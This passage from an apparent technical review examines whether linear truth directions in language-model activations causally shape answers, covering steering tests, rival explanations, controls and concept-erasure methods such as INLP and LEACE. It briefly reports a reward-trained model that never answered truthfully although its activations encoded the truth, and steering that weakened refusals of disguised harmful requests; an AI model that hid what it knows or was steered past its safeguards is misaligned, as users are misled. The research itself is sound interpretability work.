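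The claim of independence also needs caution. In Gemma-2-9B, the first direction in each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference in means, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The other directions had similarities of a few billionths. Even random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually overlap far more than that, so the search procedure almost certainly forced these to be perpendicular to the difference in means. The experiment supports the claim that a model's answers respond to pushes in many directions, which is weaker than the claim that the model stores truth in five separate places.

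The side effects on the models' replies to ordinary instructions were small, with an average KL divergence between 0.026 and 0.045, where 0 means no change. But the search penalized such changes, and the researchers discarded any cone with a divergence above 0.1, so low values were partly guaranteed.

### From judging a statement to completing it

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested whether truth directions affect what a model writes when it has not been asked to judge whether a statement is true. They used 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They cut off each statement before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is located in", and pushed the last token's activation along a truth direction, once forward and once backward. Then they measured the change in the log probability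 of the correct ending (here "Latvia") and of random tokens of the same length.

The random tokens serve as a control for pushes that raise or lower everything at once. If Δ is the change in log probability after a forward (+) or backward (−) push, the effect specific to the correct ending is

β₃ = (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the correct ending) − (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the random tokens)

Suppose the forward push raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and the backward push lowers it by 0.3, a difference of 0.8. If the same pushes change the log probabilities of the random tokens by +0.2 and −0.1, a difference of 0.3, then β₃ is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

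The researchers set the dose at one or three times the standard deviation of each probe's scores. To compare results across models, they divided the absolute value of β₃ by the variation it left unexplained. They call this the normalized interaction effect (NIE), which is different from the NIE that Marks and Tegmark report.

Difference in means did worst. At the higher dose, its effect was statistically significant in 24 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, with an average size of 0.155. At the lower dose, it was significant in only 7. The researchers' own probe, which uses the signal in every token of a statement instead of only the last, did best. At the higher dose, its effect was significant in 41 combinations, with an average size of 0.439. A method by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that treats truth and negation as separate directions did almost as well, with a significant effect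 in 40 combinations and an average size of 0.411.

These results don't contradict the flips in LLaMA-2, because the task is different. At the word "in", the statement about Riga is not yet true or false, so the push can only affect which ending the model prefers. But the results show that how well a direction changes verdicts doesn't reliably predict how well it works on other tasks. The comparison between methods is less certain, because the doses depend on each probe's scores and the pushes may therefore differ in length.

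Two features of the measure also make success easier than it sounds. Because the researchers took the absolute value of β₃, a direction would count as having an effect even if pushing toward "true" along it made the correct ending less likely. And because the measure compares the correct ending with random tokens, a push that favoured country names in general over irrelevant words would pass, even if it favoured "Estonia" as much as "Latvia".

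### How far the result reaches

Marks and Tegmark flipped the model's verdicts from true to false and from false to true, which shows that their truth direction is sufficient to change its judgment in a prompt with labeled examples and a forced choice. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, rightly treats this as more specific evidence of causal use than a probe's accuracy. But the statements were so simple that the direction might represent "commonly believed" or "easy to verify" instead of "true", as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

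Flipping a verdict by adding a truth direction doesn't show that the model normally reaches its verdict this way. In the 70B model, patching had revealed no middle group for statements about Spanish words, yet adding the direction around the full stop changed the model's verdicts on them. Later layers can evidently respond to a truth signal at a position where one may not usually occur.

The result also doesn't hold for every direction that can be used to detect truth accurately. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that, after reward training, never answered truthfully in one type of trial, although a linear probe could detect the truth perfectly from its activations. Adding small multiples of the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials per condition.

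Effects tend to be smaller when models answer questions instead of judging statements. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a learned correctness direction on 617 questions. In Qwen2-7B, going from the strongest backward push to the strongest forward push changed the result by 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than one point for a random direction. In four other models of similar or smaller size, the change ranged from 2.8 to 10 points. The smallest change was in Gemma-2-2B, where the random direction moved the result 3.1 points the other way. On another set of questions, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that steering mostly made models more confident in answers they already had right and seldom corrected wrong ones.

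## What else could explain a flipped judgment?

When Marks and Tegmark added their truth direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations, the model labeled false statements TRUE. It might have done the same if the direction represented plausible text, the recall of a familiar fact, or the word TRUE. Adding the direction might also have activated a pathway to the answer that the model doesn't normally use, or disrupted the model so much that its answers no longer depended on the statement.

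### Plausible text

Marks and Tegmark built a set of 10,000 texts to test whether their probes only detected plausible wording. They had LLaMA-13B generate passages of up to 100 tokens, and ended each one with either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. The passages were texts such as the start of a market report on sweaters or a question about programming, not factual statements. The researchers used the difference in means between the two kinds of ending as a likely-text direction, which they added and subtracted just as they had the truth directions.

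The likely-text direction had NIEs of .70 and .54 in the 13B model. In the 70B model, its NIEs were .68 from false to true and .27 from true to false. Marks and Tegmark describe it as weaker than the truth directions, and it was much weaker from true to false in the 70B model. But from false to true in that model, it had a higher NIE than three of the four truth directions found by difference in means. The exception was the direction trained on cities and their negations, which reached .81.

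The choice of test statements may help explain a flipped judgment. For the statements about Spanish words, truth correlates at .95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. A model could label these statements almost perfectly by judging how plausible they are, and an intervention that made a statement seem more plausible would then change its label.

The best evidence against plausibility as the full explanation comes from negated statements, where truth and probability are negatively correlated. The correlation is −.63 for negated statements about cities and −.89 for those about Spanish words, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns France the highest probability of any country. On datasets like these, the probes trained on likely text did worse than chance. Truth probes, by contrast, did better on negated statements about Spanish words when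 they were trained on negated statements about cities. The model's activations therefore contain information about truth beyond plausibility.

That evidence is about reading truth, however. Marks and Tegmark pushed only on plain Spanish statements, where truth and plausibility agree. Their strongest direction in the 13B model came from city statements and their negations together, where plausibility largely cancels out. This counts against plausibility as the whole explanation. Pushing on negated statements would be a sharper test, because a familiar pairing there is a reason to answer FALSE. A push toward plausibility should then make TRUE less likely, while a push toward truth should make it more likely.

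### The words TRUE and FALSE

Marks and Tegmark measured every effect as P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). A direction that only made the model more likely to output the word TRUE would also score well, because adding it would raise this difference and subtracting it would lower it for any statement.

Two details of their method make this less likely. They computed the direction from statements that came without a request for a label, so the model had no obvious reason to be preparing to output "TRUE". They also applied the push around the full stop, where the residual stream directly predicts only the next word of the prompt. Attention heads have to carry the change to the final token before it can affect the label. The objection applies more strongly to Yu and colleagues' directions, which worked best at the final token, where activations in the later layers already decode to words like "true".

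Changing the answer words directly tests whether a direction represents truth or just promotes a particular word. Researchers can swap the labels in the prompt's examples, so that true statements are labeled FALSE, or use the letters A and B and vary which one stands for true. Steering along a truth direction should then promote whichever label currently means true, rather than the same word every time. The test is informative only if the unsteered model reliably follows the new labels.

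Researchers can run a broader test by changing the format, asking the model to correct or explain a statement so that no single word decides the result. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's completion test removes the labels, but it also changes the task from judging statements to completing them. Marks and Tegmark did not vary the answer words, so their flips alone can't rule out a direction that represents the word TRUE rather than truth itself.

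### A pathway the model does not normally use

A patch can change an answer exactly as if it had changed a feature, even though the model does not use the patched direction for that feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It arises in subspace patching, where researchers transfer only the part of an activation that lies along a direction v of length 1. If h is the activation in the current run and h′ the one in the other run, the patch replaces h with

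h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Their smallest example is a network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then outputs the third plus twice the second. The third value carries x to the output. The first also equals x but is disconnected, meaning that it cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

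Suppose the input is 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and the patch comes from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third value produces (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two values, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), also produces an output of 5. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the third value is still 1. The patch used the difference in the disconnected first value to change the dormant second value, which changed the output.

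Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Each layer has a feed-forward part that expands a token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses it back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded activation can't affect anything that follows. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, where the right answer is Mary. The researchers optimized a direction so that patching along it would make the model behave as if the two names had come in the opposite order.

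The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Patch in layer 8 | Feed-forward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected dimensions, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers still found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require the layer to have learned anything about the task. In the residual stream, "disconnected" means ignored by the three attention heads that mainly copy the name. Removing the disconnected part there made little difference.

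The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at almost any layer. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's edits closely resemble interventions along a single direction over a range of middle layers in GPT2-XL. They also found that these interventions stopped working once the disconnected part was removed.

Some of the researchers who had developed the optimization method disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the test to the toy network's third value, which everyone accepts as genuine. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a part that the output ignores. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so this genuine direction fails the test.

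However, the patch gives 20% only if the vector is left shorter than length 1. If it is first rescaled to length 1, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the patch gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss. It also restores the full effect of the supposedly illusory direction, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden values. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions here. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy network because rotating its coordinates reverses the roles, so the argument has to rest on real models.

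In their reply, Wu and colleagues point out that the feed-forward patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A patch can remove half of a model's preference without changing its answer, for example by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues consider removing 46.7% of the preference a large effect for one component, since three like it would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that Makelov and colleagues derived each direction for changing facts from a single pair of facts, so the directions would probably not work on others. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching changed the answer as intended in about 4% of cases in the feed-forward part and 70% in the residual stream. The two groups agree on the measurements and mainly disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word.

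Truth directions usually lie in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend for this kind of search. Using difference in means also protects against dormant directions, because true and false statements have the same average along them, so they contribute nothing to μ⁺ − μ⁻. Directions that researchers find by optimizing the model's answer, as Yu and colleagues did, lack this protection.

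Pushing activations along a difference-in-means direction can still flip a judgment through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This can happen if the push is too large, or if the direction varies among statements about cities but not normally among those about Spanish words. The flips on Spanish words in LLaMA-2-70B, where patching had found no middle group, may be an example. Researchers can check by measuring how much ordinary test statements differ along the direction and keeping the push within that range.

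### Recall of a fact

A direction might also reflect whether the model is using something it has learned about the subject, even if its answer is false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 12,293 unfinished statements, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may answer "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago, and the same association would give the right answer to a question about where he studied.

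A model's wrong answer was classed as associated with the subject if blocking attention from the last token to the subject's name changed the predicted probabilities by more than the average change for correct answers. Other wrong answers were classed as unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Probes on the last token's activations separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of .93. This is the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and .5 is chance. For associated errors, the AUROC was only .69. In Mistral-7B, the two figures were .92 and .63. Fine-tuning also worked less well on associated errors. After training on examples of unassociated errors, LLaMA declined to answer 82% of new questions of that type, compared with only 33% after training on associated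 errors.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect recall, not truthfulness. This matters for the LLaMA-2 experiments because Marks and Tegmark made their false statements by pairing cities and words with random wrong answers. These statements match nothing the model has learned, so a recall direction would separate them from true ones as well as a truth direction would. Training on negations cancels recall, as it does plausibility, but here too the experiments pushed activations only on plain statements.

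The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. An AUROC of .69 is poor but above chance, so some information about correctness remains. Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject also guarantees part of their resemblance to correct answers, although the researchers found further similarities that the sorting did not guarantee. And if a model has learned that Obama was born in Chicago, a state that represents truth should place that answer on the "true" side, and in Harding's terms the state would be misrepresenting the fact.

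One way to separate the two readings is to test errors that a model makes when completing a sentence but labels false when asked to judge them. These errors should group with correct answers along a recall direction but with false answers along a truth direction. Cheang and colleagues did not collect such judgments or steer along any direction.

### Disturbance from the push itself

To measure how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone, researchers add control directions of the same length at the same tokens and layers. The simplest control is a random direction. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so it disturbs the activations by the same amount but barely moves them along the truth direction. Researchers need many random directions, because any single one may have an unusually small effect. If a truth direction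 has a larger effect than 99 random ones, another random direction would have a 1 in 100 chance of doing the same.

Random directions are a weak control because many of them affect nothing the model uses. A stronger control is a direction for an unrelated feature, such as sentiment or topic, along which activations normally vary. If c is that direction and d is the truth direction with length 1, researchers subtract (c·d)d from c to make it perpendicular to d, then rescale the result to the length of the push along d. They can also set the strength of each direction so that all of them cause the same side effects.

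Marks and Tegmark compare truth directions with one another and with the likely-text direction, but not with random ones. Their results still allow a check on damage. Writing PD⁻* and PD⁺* for the probability differences after the push, the two NIEs add up to

1 + (PD⁻* − PD⁺*) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

If the push only destroys the information, true and false statements end up with the same value, and the NIEs for the two pushes (false to true and true to false) add up to 1. A model reduced to guessing could therefore have an NIE of about .5 for each push. For the direction trained on cities and negations, the sum is 1.82 in the 13B model and 1.76 in the 70B model, so this kind of damage can't explain the flips.

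For the likely-text direction, the sum is 1.24 in the 13B model and 0.95 in the 70B model. In the 70B model, adding the direction moved false statements 68% of the way from the normal value for false statements to the normal value for true ones. Subtracting it left true statements at 73% on the same scale, so both groups ended at nearly the same value. This looks more like lost information than plausibility controlling the judgment, which weakens the plausibility explanation for the 70B model.

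A push that flips the intended answers may also change other behaviour. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish between preserving a model's general abilities, preserving behaviour closely related to the target, and preserving that related behaviour under misleading or adversarial prompts. They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

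In the experiment most closely related to truth, they steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned. For example, the text might say that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. They then asked questions with no text, and with a distracting text about the 1996 championship. The table gives accuracy before and after steering along a difference in means. In the second column, an answer counts as correct if it follows the supplied text. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

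| Model | Contradicting text | MMLU | No text | Distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 52% | 55% → 62% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 80% | 62% → 60% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 62% | 49% → 44% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 69% | 29% → 24% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

The models mostly kept their general knowledge and their ability to answer questions without any text, but distracting text misled them far more often. All five methods lowered accuracy on questions with such text by 10 to 25 percentage points. Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests, but complied more often when a prompt disguised the harm.

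The experiment compared steering only with the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much steering in a random direction would have reduced performance. It also didn't test a direction for factual truth. But the results show that normal scores on general benchmarks are poor evidence of selectivity, and that a truth direction needs testing on inputs where a cruder feature would give the wrong answer.

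### Controls that would separate the explanations

Testing both plain and negated statements, each with normal and swapped labels, would address several explanations at once. Let t be the effect of steering through truth, p its effect through plausibility or familiar recall, and w its effect on the word TRUE itself. If these effects are additive and the unsteered model answers correctly in all four conditions, the log odds of TRUE over FALSE should change as follows.

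| Condition | Statements | Labels | Change in log odds of TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | Plain | Normal | t + p + w |
| S₂ | Negated | Normal | t − p + w |
| S₃ | Plain | Swapped | −t − p + w |
| S₄ | Negated | Swapped | −t + p + w |

The effect through truth is then

t = (S₁ + S₂ − S₃ − S₄) / 4

If the four changes are 3, 1, −2 and 0, then t is 1.5, p is 1 and w is 0.5. In an experiment with only plain statements and normal labels, the whole change of 3 would have looked like an effect of truth.

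Damage could still be mistaken for t if researchers added the push only to false statements, because a damaged model moves away from whichever label it would normally choose. They would have to add the same push to true statements, where damage should weaken the correct answer and a truth direction should not. Random and unrelated directions of the same length should give a t near zero in every condition. To rule out an abnormal pathway, researchers would need to check that the effect appears at strengths within the normal range for the test statements, and that patching in only the natural difference along the direction also changes the answer. The test set should include familiar but false associations that the model rejects, since random false pairings can't separate truth from recall.

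## Does removing truth directions damage factual answers?

Adding a truth direction can change a model's verdict even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. To test whether the model relies on it, researchers remove the direction and check whether the answers get worse. The removal methods are precise, but there is little evidence on how removal affects factual answers. Some studies show only that a probe can no longer recover the label, which doesn't establish whether the answers changed.

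### From one direction to every linear trace

The simplest method is directional ablation, which sets an activation's component along one direction to zero. How much information about truth this removes depends on the direction. In the earlier example with two coordinates, true statements sit at (f + 1, f) and false ones at (f − 1, f), where f is an unrelated feature. Suppose f averages zero. Ablating the difference in means moves every statement to (0, f), which removes all information about truth. Ablating the logistic regression direction (1, −1) moves true statements to (f + ½, f + ½) and false ones to (f − ½, f − ½). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can still partly separate true statements from false ones.

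Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues designed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020 to remove such remnants. Researchers train a linear probe, project its direction out of the activations, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. In the example, the second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves every statement at (0, 0), which erases f along with truth. On real activations, INLP can take dozens of rounds, and each one may remove something the model needs for another purpose.

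RLACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits in advance how many directions it removes. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as an adversarial game in which researchers train a linear predictor to recover the label and a transformation to prevent this by removing only a few directions. For a label with two values, such as true and false, removing one direction is enough.

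Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced this search with a formula. They first proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. Equal average activations are sufficient because a linear predictor's average score for a class equals its score at the class's average activation. Every class therefore has the same average score. With a convex loss, such as the one logistic regression minimizes, variation around that average cannot reduce the loss, so the predictor does no better than one that gives every statement the same score.

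LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. Let μ be the average of all activations, δ the difference in means and Σ the covariance matrix, and let w = Σ⁻¹δ. For a true/false label, the formula then reduces to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

The fraction measures how far the activation lies toward "true" along w, the direction that best separates the groups. LEACE then subtracts that multiple of the difference in means, δ. In the example, w points along (1, −1) and δ is (2, 0). For a true statement the fraction is ½, so LEACE subtracts (1, 0) and leaves (f, f). For a false statement the fraction is −½, and the result is again (f, f). LEACE therefore removes truth and keeps f in both coordinates, whereas directional ablation also erased f from the first. *MidSteer* (2026) proves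 that the two methods give the same result when the activations have zero mean and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors, and only data like those used to compute the averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it also doesn't force an AUROC of .5. For example, if every false statement scores 0, while 90% of true statements score 1 and the other 10% score −9, both groups average 0, but a random true statement outscores a random false one 90% of the time.

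### Where the necessity test comes from

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the test of removing a property and measuring the damage to behaviour in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to remove a grammatical property from the final-layer activations of BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

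The table gives results for sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. Without any removal, BERT predicted 94% of these words correctly. The third column gives the probe's accuracy before the removal and, in brackets, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
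|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy and damage were almost uncorrelated. This is weak evidence by itself, because there are only six properties and INLP removed very different numbers of directions. Grammatical relations seem to matter most, but removing 738 random directions from a 768-dimensional space was almost as destructive. The clearer evidence is that removing phrase boundaries did no harm, even though a probe could read them well.

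Even this result depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context, accuracy was 57.7% before any directions were removed. Removing phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last.

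To test whether the damage came from losing the property itself, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. This fully restored accuracy for coarse parts of speech but not for grammatical relations, so in the latter case INLP had removed other information as well. They also examined the model's mistakes. With the words hidden, removing coarse parts of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Some small grammatical words turned into unrelated content words, such as "rotate" in place of "and", as expected if the model had lost part-of-speech information.

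The method of removal can also change the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, removing the information at one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and left no part-of-speech information that a linear probe could use. The largest effect on BERT's predictions came at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so researchers relying on INLP would have focused on the wrong part of the model.

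### When only the probe fails

*The Confidence Manifold* used RLACE and INLP to remove truth directions from activations recorded after correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. It measured how well a probe could distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones. The table gives the probe's AUROC.

| Model | Before removal | After RLACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
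| GPT-2 | .766 | .482 | .58 |
| GPT-2 Large | .792 | .505 | .60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .941 | .479 | .73 |
| Mistral-7B | .918 | .498 | .72 |
| Qwen2-7B | .908 | .505 | .75 |

RLACE reduced the probe's accuracy to chance in all five models. INLP left much of the information in place after 32 rounds, which can happen when each probe's direction differs from the difference in means.

The paper's conclusion that the direction is necessary holds for the probe, but these figures don't show that it holds for the model. RLACE searches for the edit that makes a linear predictor fail, and with two labels such an edit always exists, so a score near .5 shows that the algorithm worked. To test whether the model depends on the direction, researchers would have to put the edited activations back into the running model and ask it the questions again. The paper doesn't report any answers from the model after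 the direction was removed.

The same limit applies to the paper's estimate of how many dimensions truth occupies. The paper used distributed alignment search to find a small set of dimensions that flips a prediction when their values are swapped between a correct and an incorrect answer. One to five dimensions worked best. But the search ran on saved activations, and the flipped prediction came from a classifier trained on those activations.

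Only the paper's steering test, described earlier, measured what a model writes. About 61% of Qwen2-7B's answers were wrong after the strongest backward push, 56% without steering, and 52% after the strongest forward push, a swing of 9.1 points. Steering along the random direction or one at right angles to the probe's made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that the direction affects the answers, though the effect is modest. It doesn't show that the model needs the direction to answer correctly. Pushing an activation toward "false" adds a misleading signal rather than removing the direction, and that signal could cause wrong answers even in a model that doesn't need the direction. The scoring was also crude, because an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the reference list of correct answers than with the list of incorrect ones, so a change of wording could change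 the score.

### Does removing a falsehood bring the truth back?

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, removed directions from Minerva-7B-Instruct while it ran and read its answers. The model was trained on roughly equal parts Italian and English text. The researchers took 25 facts and presented a falsehood about each in five ways. The model usually corrected a falsehood when they stated it openly and then asked for the truth. It accepted 18 of the 25 when they wrote the prompt as if the falsehood were true, for example by asking in Italian how many people live in "London, the capital of France."

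The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly. In 25 of these cases, the researchers could still read the correct word (here "Paris") in the later layers using a lens, a method that translates an activation into scores for the words in the vocabulary. The lens also assigns each word a direction in the residual stream. Davide and Collovà ablated one such direction at every token in layers 19 to 29, then had the model answer the 25 prompts again.

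| Direction removed | Answers changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The false word | 22 of 25 | 11 |
| The true word | 12 of 25 | 0 |
| Random | 7 of 25 | 0 |
| An unrelated word | 3 of 25 | 0 |
| The truth probe | 3 of 25 | 0 |

Removing the false word's direction restored the true answer in 11 cases and made the answer worse in three. Two people judged these answers and the ones for the random direction without knowing which were which. They agreed on whether the model had corrected itself in 84% of the answers for the false word. Removing the true word's direction changed about half of the answers but corrected none, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the corrections.

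The researchers also checked whether ablation removes its intended target. They took 116 prompts that the model answered correctly and ablated the direction of the true word. The true word disappeared from 99 answers, compared with 3 when they ablated a random direction. The sentences otherwise stayed intact. For example, the model still wrote a sentence about who painted the Mona Lisa, but with "Italian painter" in place of the artist's name.

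This check shows that the procedure works, but it removed a direction for a particular word. A direction for "Leonardo" would help the model write "Leonardo" whether or not that was the right answer. So if the model stops writing the name after that direction is removed, this doesn't show that it relies on a general representation of truth.

The truth probe comes closer to testing that, and the researchers conclude from its failure that being able to read truth doesn't imply control over the answer. The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The probe was only about 61% accurate in the layers where the researchers removed its direction, compared with 77% at layer 10, where it worked best, and 50% for guessing. Because the probe used logistic regression, removing its direction may also have left truth readable along other directions.

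Another problem is that this test uses wrong answers. If a model relies on a truth direction to answer correctly, removing that direction should damage its correct answers, but there is little reason to expect the removal to repair wrong ones. The test should have removed the probe's direction on the 116 correct answers, but the check on those answers covered only the true word and a random direction.

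The earlier experiments that measured judgments after a removal had mixed results. Yu and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues flipped some or nearly all of the answers, while Pandey found almost no change. None of them removed all linearly readable information about truth and then asked ordinary factual questions. Davide and Collovà asked such questions, but they tested only one model on 25 prompts, with a probe that barely worked in the layers they edited.

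### Why unchanged answers prove little

If researchers remove all information about truth from one layer and the model answers as well as before, the information may survive elsewhere. LEACE guarantees that no linearly decodable information about truth remains in the activations it edits, but attention heads may already have copied that information to other tokens, which the edit doesn't change.

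Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, without masking the input words, probes on subsequent layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. After removals from later layers, probe accuracy was 17 to 46 points below normal. A model may also be able to recompute a statement's truth from its words after an edit removes that information.

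Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing to prevent this. They apply LEACE to the first layer, run the edited activations through to the next layer, compute a new edit there, and repeat this until the last layer. They work in order because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. They tested the method on parts of speech in models of up to 30 billion parameters. They also called for experiments that measure behaviour as well and target much narrower concepts, and truth would be an obvious candidate for these.

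Even scrubbing can miss information that the model encodes non-linearly. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing and every linear probe fails. But the true statements are those whose two coordinates have the same sign, which a transformer's feed-forward layers can compute. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

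Finally, answering factual questions may not require the truth direction. To name the capital of Australia, a model has to recall "Canberra", but it may not need to represent whether a finished statement about Canberra is true. Even if removing the direction leaves such answers intact, the model may still need the direction to judge statements that someone else has made.

### Why worse answers prove little

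A large drop in accuracy can mean that the edit damaged something else. Belrose and colleagues measured such damage by using two methods to remove part-of-speech information from LLaMA-13B. The table gives the model's prediction error in bits per byte of text.

| Removal at every layer | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| Random directions | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.84 |
| SAL, an older method | 3.26 |

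Both methods remove the linearly readable information, but SAL ignores correlations between features and does far more damage. Its result is even worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its frequency alone. If the researchers had used only SAL, they would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. The random control would not have exposed the error, because removing random directions had no measurable effect.

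LEACE can also overestimate the damage from removing truth, because it removes whatever correlates with the label in the training statements. For example, truth and plausibility almost coincide in Marks and Tegmark's Spanish statements. An eraser computed from those statements would also remove the average difference in plausibility, which a model probably needs to write almost anything. Including negated statements would reduce the overlap, as it did for steering.

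The kind of mistake the model makes would help distinguish these explanations, as it did for BERT's determiners. Losing general information should make the model write worse on every subject and sometimes produce nonsense. If it loses only information about truth, it should still name a city when asked for the capital of Australia, but more often answer Sydney instead of Canberra.

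## Is the best direction for reading truth also the best for changing answers?

In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction found by difference in means flipped the model's judgments far more effectively than the one found by logistic regression, although both read truth about equally well. Experiments on newer models also find that the direction that reads truth best is usually not the one that changes answers most. The size of this gap depends on the model, the prompt and the concept.

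### Why the two directions differ

A probe's direction can differ from the difference in means because it cancels an unrelated feature, as in the earlier example, or because it gives less weight to noisy coordinates. Suppose truth raises each of two coordinates by 1 on average, so the difference in means is (1, 1). Among true statements and among false ones, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. The second coordinate carries the same signal with more noise, so a good probe gives it less weight. If the activations follow normal distributions and the coordinates vary independently, the best probe divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives the weights (1, 1/9). This direction is about 39 degrees away from the difference in means.

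The AUROC of a direction w depends on how far apart it places the average true and false scores, compared with how much the scores vary:

AUROC = Φ(distance between averages / √(2 × variance of scores))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Direction | Distance between averages | Variance of scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (1, 1) | 2 | 10 | .67 |
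| Best probe (1, 1/9) | 1.11 | 1.11 | .77 |

The better probe gives a less natural direction for changing activations. Adding (1, 1) to the average false activation produces the average true one. Adding the probe's direction, (1, 1/9), moves the first coordinate the full distance but the second only a ninth of it. Moving the second coordinate by 1 along this direction would move the first by 9, which is nine times its standard deviation.

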